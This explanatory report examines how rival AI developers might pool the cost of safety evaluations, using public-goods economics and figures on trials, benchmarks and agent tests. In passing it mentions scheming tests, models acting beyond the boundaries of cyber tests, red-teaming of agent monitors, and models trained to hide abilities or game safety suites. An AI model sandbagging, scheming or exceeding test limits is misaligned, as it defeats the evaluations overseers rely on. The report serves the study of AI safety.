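# Sharing the Cost of AI Safety Evaluations Among Competing Developers

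## What is being shared, and what does it mean to share the cost?

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Frontier developers compete for customers and staff, but they worry about many of the same things their models might do and need much the same tools to test for them. Sharing the cost of those tools means that rivals jointly pay for work that each would otherwise pay for alone or leave to somebody else.

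In biology, for example, every frontier developer needs to know whether its models would help a beginner with the laboratory work involved in making a dangerous virus. The beginners, laboratory and tasks can be the same for every company, so one well-made experiment could serve them all. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this sort with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants could switch freely between models, however, so the result covers the three companies together and not each one separately.

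The fixed cost of a test, F, is the cost of creating it, which does not depend on how many models it is used on. The marginal cost, m, is the extra cost of testing one more model. If n developers each build their own version, they pay n(F + m) in total. If they build one version and run it on every model, they pay F + nm, which saves (n − 1)F. Five companies would therefore save four times the cost of creating the test.

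### The tools

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the research group SecureBio, measures an ability. It is among the outside evaluations listed in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* reports that the research group Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 model for a tendency called scheming, roughly the covert pursuit of aims that nobody gave it. The biology trial is an uplift study, a more expensive type of evaluation that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help.

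An evaluation suite is a fixed set of such tests, with scoring rules, that testers can run on many models. For example, the industry consortium MLCommons has a suite called AILuminate, which uses a large set of prompts to test whether a model gives harmful answers.

In red-teaming, skilled people try to make a model or its safeguards fail, either directly or with tools they have built. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI distinguishes red-teaming from expert probing, in which specialists try a model on realistic work of their own and rate how much it would help a novice.

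An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. An incident database collects reports of such events so that others can learn from them. A typical entry might be OpenAI's (2026) disclosure that its models had acted beyond the boundaries of cybersecurity tests at two outside testing partners. Any other company that uses outside testers would want to know how that happened.

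### Public goods, club goods and working hours

Whether competitors can share a tool, and whether they will pay for it, depends on two properties, rivalry and excludability. A good is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its holder can shut out people who have not paid. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues illustrate the four combinations with examples from international affairs. A stable climate is a public good because one person's enjoyment of it doesn't reduce anyone else's and nobody can easily be kept from it. A satellite network is a club good because many can use it at once but the operator can bar non-payers. Ocean fish stocks are a common good because they are open to all but run down with use. An oil reserve is a private good because it is both rivalrous and excludable.

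Applied to safety tools, the scheme comes out like this.

| Tool | Does use leave less for others? | Can the holder shut out non-payers? | Closest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evaluation suite | No, unless the questions leak into training | No | Public good |
| Confidential evaluation suite | No, while the questions stay secret | Yes | Club good |
| Members-only incident database | No | Yes | Club good |
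| Red-teamers' time | Yes | Yes | Private good |

Open evaluation tools can spread widely without losing value, as Blomquist and colleagues observe, but unlike clean air, they have to be built and maintained. Maintaining a published suite is a burden because once its questions are online, they can end up in the data used to train new models, and a good score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, calls for evaluation materials to be kept secure and maintained over time, so that developers have less chance to game them. A published suite is close to a public good when it first appears, but it becomes less useful over time, and somebody must pay again to replace it.

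Secrecy slows that decay and makes exclusion possible. It used to require much trust, because either the developer had to see the questions or the tester had to have access to the model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on AILuminate prompts that MLCommons had never used. Both sides first approved the code that would run the test, and the hardware certified that this code was what ran. The encrypted prompts and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) then went into a sealed-off part of Google's computers, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the run. Such an arrangement lets the owner of a suite grant or sell one run at a time without giving any user a copy.

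An incident database can be closed in the same way, but its contents come from its members. A company that paid its subscription and read every report but submitted none would still be free riding, that is, benefiting from shared work while contributing little or nothing to it. The OECD's questionnaire for AI developers includes a related question on whether they use incident reports, including those shared by other organisations. With a published suite, any company that waits for another to build it is a free rider. Blomquist and colleagues expect too little spending on safety because a company bears the cost of a safety measure itself but cannot capture most of the benefit.

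Unlike a file anyone can copy, a red-teamer's time can go to only one developer at once. When METR's tester spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems, no other developer could use that time. Barnes, the head of METR, writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that hiring excellent researchers and engineers is the main constraint on METR's work, and that the pay on offer at AI companies makes hiring harder. So the developers who want independent testers are also bidding against them for staff. Red-team findings can still be shared, since a written account of a new attack is as useful to a second reader as to the first. But rivals who pool red-teaming have to decide whose systems to test first.

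### Money, kind and information

Developers contribute to shared work not only in cash but also in kind, through staff, access to models or computing credits. Hong and colleagues thank employees of six developers, including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, for help with the biology trial's design and operations, although participants used models from only three developers. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which developers meter the use of their models.

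Developers also contribute information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the assessors access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model reasons before it answers. They also supplied non-public facts about how they used and monitored AI inside the company. Outside funding could not have bought a substitute for this access and information.

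These contributions are hard to add up. A cost-sharing rule is a formula or procedure that sets how much each participant pays, and it needs a common unit. Cash provides one, but credits probably cost the developer less than their list price, and the cost of handing over information is mostly the risk that a rival learns from it. Payment in kind also doesn't leave the recipient fully independent. Barnes lists free model access among METR's own conflicting incentives.

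### Who pays now

Developers do much of the testing themselves and pay for it. Some of it would be hard to do anywhere else. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained versions of the model to be as harmful as possible to find out how dangerous a hostile user could make it. OpenAI judged that few organisations outside the major AI companies had the equipment and expertise to repeat this, and asked outsiders to review its methods instead. The drawback of self-funded testing, as Hashim complains in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, is "a private company grading its own homework" and then deciding for itself what to release.

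A developer can also hire an outsider. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors payment, in money or credits, that never depends on the result. Some assessors decline it. OpenAI also reviews and approves what they publish about the work. In a newer arrangement, an outside tester called an embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR refuses company money, so a developer can give a tester this access without paying for the work.

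Philanthropy covers part of the gap. METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals. It once accepted donations from employees of frontier AI companies, within limits, but now declines them. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* puts commitments to METR at about $71 million over the six months to August 2026. For the developers, this amounts to free riding with the donors' consent, since the companies get findings that the donors pay for.

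Governments pay too, through public testing bodies. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that working with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute has led to concrete improvements in its systems. According to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 and now includes nine countries and the European Union. It brings together public testing bodies to work on common methods of measurement. Public money also reaches private testers. The UK institute helps fund METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance.

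The remaining channel is joint industry money. A pooled fund holds contributions from several developers in a separate body, which decides how to spend them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, gave one of the three grants behind the biology trial. The other two came from Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation, so a single experiment can draw on several channels. Companies usually join joint industry schemes by choice, but a levy is compulsory, imposed either by law or by the rules of a body that firms must belong to. That body may be self-regulatory, meaning that an industry runs and funds it, and it sets and enforces rules for its members.

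### Natural partners, or a club for its funders?

Song and colleagues drew up their statement with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI who took part in a personal capacity. They describe "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely, even with competitors. These include risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some ways of verifying what a system does. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards. The reasoning is that an accident harms the whole industry, and that safety of this kind wins few customers from a rival. Economists would call this pre-competitive research, which rivals do jointly because none expects to win customers by owning it alone.

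The argument gives developers a good reason to share tests but a weaker reason to pay for them. If every developer gains from a test no matter who funds it, each has a reason to wait for another to pay. The premise that safety work gives little competitive edge is also open to doubt. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures advance a model's capabilities or require advanced capabilities to carry out, and a company may not want to share those. The aircraft makers also work under official certification, so their cooperation does not depend on goodwill alone.

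Others distrust joint bodies from the start. Their immediate target is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which The Information first reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, and hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of the same report, relays a fear that the authority would become a barrier to entry and exclude some competitors, especially open-source developers, from writing the standards. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that new organisations of this kind solve much, and said that companies and policymakers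 sometimes set them up in response to public worry. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains more broadly that a handful of executives and officials are settling high-stakes questions with no political accountability.

The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight and turned to a private one only after that plan stalled in Washington, which does not quite fit a story of companies escaping regulation. 李 reports that the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves first. But this history is little guide to how they would treat outsiders. The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. The first round would probably not cover Meta and many open-source developers, but they could come under the rules later if their models grew capable enough. If the authority kept its benchmarks secret to prevent gaming,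 those developers would be assessed against benchmarks they had not helped write and could not inspect.

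## What do safety evaluations cost, and which parts can rivals use in common?

Pooling saves the most when a test is expensive to create and cheap to run. Costs are public for three biology evaluations, which fit that description fairly well. According to METR's February 2026 figures, the trial by Hong and colleagues, a laboratory experiment with human participants, cost $1.9 million. That was more than one question set, the Virology Capabilities Test (an estimated $0.4 million), but less than another, LAB-Bench, which covers biology research ($2.9 million). METR adds that most of the trial's costs were fixed, because once researchers have recruited participants, they can easily give them one more model to use.

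### The trial and the question set

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone, with low-risk materials, on tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 76 of them access to only the internet, and 77 access to the internet and the current models of three rival developers. Both groups received safety training but no other instruction in laboratory methods.

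The main measure was whether a participant finished all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Hong and colleagues report that 4 people in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 in the internet group (6.6%) did so. Many experts had expected AI to help more. But with so few finishers, one or two lucky participants can change the result, as Active Site acknowledges in its summary. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible.

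The researchers consulted their funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over the design or conduct of the trial. Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and the pandemic-prevention nonprofit Sentinel Bio, each had one representative on a ten-member advisory board. The board assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication, so these funders had some say in whether the results were published. The Forum described the board as independent when it announced the study in *Latest from the FMF*, which slightly overstated the board's independence, given that funders sat on it.

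The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical troubleshooting in virus research and includes original micrographs and photographs. Experts wrote the questions, and the Frontier Model Forum, which supported the work through its AI Safety Fund, describes the test as validated by experts. Virologists also answered questions in their own specialties to provide a comparison, and OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them. SecureBio makes the questions available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, whether or not they have paid.

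A model can score high on such a test and still give people no measurable help in the laboratory, because novices, unlike experts, often can't spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Developers therefore learned something from the trial that they could not learn from the question sets, which makes the trial the more natural one to buy jointly.

### What six developers would save

Suppose six developers each want a trial like Active Site's. Separate trials would cost them $1.9 million each, or $11.4 million in total. If they shared one trial, each would pay about $0.32 million, a saving of 83% before counting whatever each model adds to the running costs.

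This sum overstates the savings from pooling, because a joint trial with a free choice of models, like Active Site's, gives no developer a separate result for its own model. Measuring how much each of six models helps would require six AI groups and one internet group for comparison. At 76 people a group, that makes 532 participants, against 912 in six separate trials with two groups each. Pooling would still cut recruitment by about 42%, since the six models share one comparison group. But each extra model would mean recruiting another 76 people and keeping them in a laboratory for eight weeks, so its marginal cost would not be small.

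Developers also have to draw out each model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues distinguish tests that anyone can write without access to a particular model from elicitation methods that testers must adjust to each model by trial and error. Rivals can share the tests quite easily, but elicitation takes close access to one system and repeated work on it. Adjusting the setup to the model can change its score substantially. Princeton University's *HAL* team, which runs a public leaderboard for AI agents, first ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with a standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). The team then switched to a scaffold that uses Anthropic's own Claude Code. With that change and some corrections to the grading, the model's score on a test of reproducing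 research rose so much that the team declared the test solved. A shared setup would have understated what the model could do. Something similar may have happened in the biology trial, where 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have used photographs to help with troubleshooting.

Tests of safeguards are even harder to share. The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. That was a sensible way to measure ability, but the trial did not show whether any company's filters work. Each developer has its own filters and needs people to attack them. It could borrow a rival's attack methods but would still have to try them on its own product.

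The trial took long enough that four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes a trial about every six months, to check the quicker tests that developers can run in the days or weeks before a release. At the 2025 price, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million, or about $0.63 million for each of six developers. If each ran its own trials, the six would pay $22.8 million in total. These estimates are probably high for repeats of the same study, since much of the design work is done. They may be low for future trials with teams of experts, which METR expects to be substantially harder to design and recruit for.

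The schedule also relies on companies being able to tighten their safeguards after a bad result. METR accepts that they can't do this for irreversible releases. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore cannot wait for the next joint trial and needs its own evidence before release.

### When running the test is the expensive part

Question sets cost little to run because a model answers each item once. Testing an AI agent costs more because the agent works through a task in many steps, reading files, using tools and correcting itself, and the tester pays for every step. The figures below show how much the cost varies. Each is for a single evaluation unless stated otherwise. Four come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), and the last comes from work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

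| Test | What one agent does | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software issues | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Works through general-assistant tasks | $8 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| AISI cyber range, ten runs | Attacks a simulated company network | about $850 |

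The last figure comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, where one run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and about $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The marginal cost of a test therefore depends heavily on which model is being tested, so the owner of a cheap model has a reason to object to splitting the running costs equally. A developer that tests its own model pays its own computing costs, which are presumably lower than the list price.

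A single run is seldom enough to show how reliable an agent is. On one customer-service test, an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed in all of eight runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times would cost roughly $320,000. For ordinary question sets, testers can use a hundredth of the computing and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the best reduction at 2 to 3.5 times.

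Newer models also make longer tests worthwhile. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10 and none cost as much as $60, so the expense comes from running many tasks many times. Success rates rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last. A developer that stops early may conclude that its model can't do something dangerous when the model could have done it with a larger budget.

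Long research tasks cost even more. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports average costs from $3.90 to $89.90 a task, depending on the model. *EarlyEval* (2026) notes that teams repeat their tests whenever they change a prompt, a scaffold or the model, so a developer spends more than the cost of a single run.

Human time is often the larger cost, but it is easier to share. Testers often compare agents with skilled people on the same task, and the people need to do it only once for all the models. For RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in a later study according to The Decoder, those attempts would be worth up to about $85,000. In that later study, METR (2026) estimated that each 1% speedup in training a small language model took very roughly $2,500 of human labour. Six AI models then tried the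 same problem, with up to $10,000 of computing allowed for each. Developers can reuse the human estimate in later comparisons but must pay for computing again for each new model.

These costs reduce the proportion that developers save by pooling. A test might cost $0.4 million to create, like the Virology Capabilities Test, and $36,000 to run on each model version, about what HAL would cost per model with eight repeats. A developer that tests ten versions a year would spend $0.36 million running it. Six developers would pay about $4.6 million in total if each built its own test and about $2.6 million if they built one together. That saves 44%, roughly half the proportion in the simple version of the biology example.

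Rivals could save a little more by sharing results. Developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately to run the same tests on the same models, then publish a single score that nobody else can build on. If the first to run a test published its full records in a common format, the next could spend its budget on something new. This would help outsiders more than rivals, because usually only a developer and its chosen testers can run its unreleased models. The sums are large enough to matter to everyone except the developers. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that a thorough evaluation of AI capabilities costs millions of dollars a year.

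### Leaks, ageing and common blind spots

A shared test also exposes every company that relies on it to the same failures. If its questions leak, the test is compromised for all of them, and they all miss any danger it doesn't detect.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems from public software projects, which OpenAI published in August 2024 and much of the industry adopted. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some problems, all three reproduced the original solution or exact details of the problem, which they could only have learned in training. OpenAI also re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often,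 the automatic checks rejected solutions that worked. Although three experts had reviewed every problem before release, the faulty ones were in general use for eighteen months. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the test and advises other developers to do the same.

This affects other tests too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) covers 20 benchmarks and finds base models (models before the final stages of training) that can reproduce complete questions and reference answers. When the leaked items earn no credit, some models' scores fall substantially and the ranking changes.

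The harm leaked questions do to safety depends on what a test measures. If a model has memorised the answers to a virology test, it will look more dangerous than it is, and the developer may spend money on safeguards it didn't need. Leaks are worse for tests of good behaviour. A company could train its model to refuse the exact harmful requests in a shared suite, making the model look safer than it is. Developers could also game a dangerous-capability test by training a model to do badly on it. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research showing that models can learn to hide specific abilities in this way. Leaked questions therefore do the most damage when a developer wants a low score for danger or a high score for good conduct, as developers nearly always do.

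Tests also become less useful as models improve, even if the questions never leak. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks it uses to measure how long a job an AI agent can complete. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, raising the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR described the new set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models succeed at almost everything in it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that most of the useful information in an old and widely seen test comes from the few hard questions that have not leaked.

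Blind spots are a more serious objection to pooling than leaks, because secrecy does not fix them. The biology trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing the core tasks. With six independent trials of the same size, the chance that at least one would detect such an effect rises to about 93%, whereas a single joint trial would probably miss it and all six developers would be wrongly reassured. However, six trials at the usual 5% threshold also have about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. One trial with six times as many people would be better than either option, but enlarging the trial would not fix the omissions in its design, which left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and participants with real expertise.

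Testers usually respond to leaks by keeping some questions private. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian medical policy, publishes 30 questions and withholds 112. Models did slightly worse on the public ones, though the paper cautions that this is not a test of contamination. *GIM* (2026) offers better evidence that leaks are not universal. Across 47 model configurations, scores on its public and private questions had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out as having gained from the public set. Private questions cost little extra to write, since testers still use them for scoring. The added expense comes from guarding them and running the test for users who aren't allowed to see it, perhaps with the sealed hardware that AVERI used on Google's model. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions. No one could have done OpenAI's audit without access to the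 problems and their checks.

Rotation means replacing part of the test at intervals. The Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million for 322 questions, or about $1,240 a question. Replacing a quarter of them each year would cost about $100,000, or $17,000 for each of six developers. That is cheap, but new questions would probably cost more than the old ones because they must be harder to be worth having. METR observes that models beat most biology benchmarks within months. If the whole set needs replacing every year, the fixed cost becomes an annual cost of $0.4 million, and a developer that pays for the first edition gets little use from it.

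Of these replies, only building several competing suites deals with blind spots. Thurnherr and colleagues favour grants to a range of outside groups, partly so that others can replicate results and partly so that testing does not depend on one public body whose budget might be cut. Three suites at the price of the virology test would cost $1.2 million to create, or $0.2 million for each of six developers, which is still half what each would pay to build one suite alone. Running costs would also triple. This hardly matters for question sets, but it could use up much of the saving for agent tests with many repeats.

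Money alone also cannot buy a second or third biology trial. The first took four people more than a year of full-time work, and METR names talent, especially people who can run operations well, as the main barrier to doing more. Three rival trials would require three such teams. METR advises pooling efforts and building dedicated teams, which is easier for one trial than for three.

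## Why do rivals underpay for work that benefits them all?

Each developer does best when the others pay for the shared test, however much pooling would save. Economists have a standard model of this problem, and an example with invented figures shows how large the funding shortfall can be.

### Six developers and one fund

Suppose six developers, A to F, can pay into a fund for shared evaluations. One developer pays g, and the fund's total is G, both in millions of dollars a year. The developer's payoff is

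b ln G − g

where b measures how much it gains from the work and ln is the natural logarithm. With a logarithm, each extra dollar is worth less than the last, as it would be if the fund bought the most useful tests first.

An extra dollar in the fund is worth b/G to a developer, no matter who paid it. A developer acting alone stops paying once G reaches its own b, because a further dollar would then be worth less than a dollar to it. An extra dollar is worth the sum of all six b's divided by G to the developers together, so they should keep paying until G equals that sum.

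| Developer | b ($M) | Pays voluntarily ($M) | Value to it of one more dollar at G = $6M | Value at G = $20M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | $1.00 | $0.30 |
| B | 4 | 0 | $0.67 | $0.20 |
| C | 3 | 0 | $0.50 | $0.15 |
| D | 3 | 0 | $0.50 | $0.15 |
| E | 2 | 0 | $0.33 | $0.10 |
| F | 2 | 0 | $0.33 | $0.10 |
| All six | 20 | 6 | $3.33 | $1.00 |

A pays $6 million. The other five pay nothing, because once A has paid, another dollar of spending is worth less than a dollar to each of them, even though it would bring the six developers $3.33 in total. Their combined net benefit is highest when they spend $20 million, and stopping at $6 million loses them about $10 million a year of it. If they split the $20 million in proportion to b, A would pay no more than it does now and all six would be better off.

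In "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954), Paul Samuelson set out the rule that the best total is reached when the value of one more unit, added up across everybody, falls to its cost. He traced the underlying theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. *Public Goods and Private Goods*, a set of lecture notes, derives the rule for two people choosing the size of a flat. They should take more space as long as the amounts each would give up for it together cover the extra cost, even if neither would pay that much alone.

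Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explained why groups often fail to act on an interest that all their members share. Olson made an exception for what he called a privileged group, which Blomquist and colleagues describe as having the resources and the incentive to provide the good whatever others do. Developer A is in that position here, but it provides only 30% of what the six developers need.

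The simple form of the payoff produces the extreme result that A pays for everything. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian finds the same pattern when a computer system's reliability depends on the sum of several people's efforts. Only the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does any work. A larger group does not help. If a seventh developer joined with a b of 3, the best total would rise to $23 million, while voluntary giving would stay at $6 million.

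Varian also shows that the outcome can get worse when one party moves first. If A could commit to paying nothing before the others chose, B would put in $4 million. The fund would shrink by a third, but A would be about $3.6 million better off than when it paid. The developer with the most to gain from shared testing therefore has a reason to announce early that it has no budget for such testing.

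### When one gift replaces another

If a foundation gives the fund $2 million, A still wants a total of $6 million, so it cuts its own payment to $4 million. The total doesn't change, and the foundation has in effect given its money to A. A grant of $8 million would end A's payments and raise the total by only $2 million.

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) established the general theory behind this underpayment. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) recalls one of its surprising results, that givers who pay a fixed tax spent on the good cut their own gifts by the full amount of the tax. Moving income from one giver to another also leaves the total unchanged, because the giver who gains income gives more and the one who loses it gives less by the same amount. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles,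 2020) stresses that this holds only if everyone involved already gives and continues to give.

In the general theory, outside money makes the givers better off, unlike money raised by taxing them, so they usually keep up part of their giving and the total rises somewhat. Barbieri and Malueg show that when the parties keep some of their circumstances private, the displacement of their giving can be less than, equal to or more than one for one. Rival developers probably know little about how much the others value a given test, so there is little reason to expect exactly one-for-one displacement in practice.

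Still, the theory gives donors and governments a reason to ask what developers would have paid without their funding. The answer is not obvious even for METR, which refuses company money. A donor's grant to METR cannot replace a developer's gift to it, but could replace money the developer would have spent elsewhere, such as on its own testing.

### How rivalry changes the wish to pay

In the example so far, A doesn't care what the fund does for the other five. Real competitors do care. A shared test might help a rival release a product sooner and take A's customers. But an accident harms the whole industry, so A also benefits from a test that prevents one at a rival.

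Let s be the value A puts on each dollar of benefit to the others. A then pays $(6 + 14s) million, because the other five b's add up to 14. That is $4.6 million if s is −0.1 and $7.4 million if s is +0.1. If A counts each dollar its rivals gain as a loss of 43 cents or more, it pays nothing.

The sign of s probably varies by tool. Blomquist and colleagues think testing protocols and incident-response procedures can be clearly separated from work that makes models more capable, but they are less confident about evaluation frameworks that require sophisticated AI reasoning. A developer might therefore gladly share a set of virology questions but keep its elicitation methods to itself.

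Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how fast developers race when they compete but share the danger. The model doesn't cover how they split the cost of testing. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. Faster research improves its odds of winning a commercial prize by arriving earlier, but leaves less time to learn about safety. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them have at stake. Gan fixes safety research at 5% of computing power and leaves out revenue from customers during the race.

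The model turns on how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. Under a common rule that binds everyone, the answer is r, the monthly rate at which developers discount the future. For a developer racing N − 1 rivals it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry has at stake. The first term is Nr because each developer counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds, one third if there are three developers, but keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner. The second term is the pull of the prize. Gan uses three developers, with r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. A racing developer then accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the accumulated danger by about 8.3 percentage points, 33 times what the common rule requires.

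Gan applies this to a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing developers use half their computing power for capability research and take 18 months to get through the period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they use 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe.

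These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing developers would spend exactly half their computing power on research. If the danger at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. If the danger is below about 11.8%, no value of κ produces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although the surveys do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

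In this model, if every developer published its capability findings at once, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the prize would no longer reward speed. Each developer's research would also move everyone's arrival date and danger together, so each developer would weigh the two as the common rule does and slow to the coordinated pace. This is an ideal case, and Gan notes that publication delays, private research and access by foreign rivals would all weaken the result. It also requires everyone to publish, since a developer that published alone would give away its lead.

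Developers that publish their safety findings still compete for the same prize. In the closest case that Gan calculates, safety research becomes 25% more productive. If developers kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the chance falls only to 66%, so going faster cancels about a quarter of the safety gain. If shared evaluations work in a similar way, they would still be worth having but would do little to slow the race.

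### Best and weakest contributors

In the example, the value of the fund depends on the sum of what everyone pays. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities: best-shot goods, where only the largest contribution counts, and weakest-link goods, where only the smallest does. Varian illustrates the difference with a city's defences. The highest of several walls may decide whether the city holds, but if there is a single wall of uneven height, its lowest point decides.

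An evaluation suite is close to a best-shot good. Once somebody has built a good virology test, a worse one adds little, although a second good test may catch dangers the first one misses. The value of an incident database is closer to a sum, since each company's reports tell the others something new. It also depends partly on the weakest link, because the company that hides its accidents may be the one with the most to report.

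Red-teaming produces written accounts of new attacks, which add up across developers as incident reports do. It is also meant to provide protection, but that depends on the weakest developer. Someone who wants help with a weapon can look for the model with the poorest safeguards, and one careless company is enough to cause an accident.

Voluntary spending comes closer to the best level for a weakest-link good. Suppose the six developers each spend money on their own safeguards, and the benefit to each is b ln x, where x is the lowest amount any of them spends. E and F will spend no more than $2 million each, and the others gain nothing by exceeding that, so all six spend $2 million. The best amount would be $3.33 million each, so voluntary spending reaches 60% of the ideal, compared with 30% for the shared fund. The six could also get stuck at a lower amount, even zero, since no developer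 gains by raising its spending alone. Varian thinks the highest of these outcomes is the likely one because everybody prefers it.

Laboratory results support this. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. This makes pooling harder, because question suites, which are among the easiest tools to share, are best-shot goods, the kind each developer is most tempted to wait for another to provide.

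Paying for an evaluation suite doesn't make a careless developer use it. For weakest-link goods, Varian finds that a legal standard of care can produce the right effort if anyone who falls below it must pay for the resulting harm. Making parties pay for harm regardless of the care they took does not work in general.

### What people do in the laboratory

The basic model predicts almost complete free riding in many experiments, but people usually start out more generous. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of 12 such studies in which purely selfish players would give nothing. People gave 40% to 60% of their money on average in the early rounds, but by the last round, 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing.

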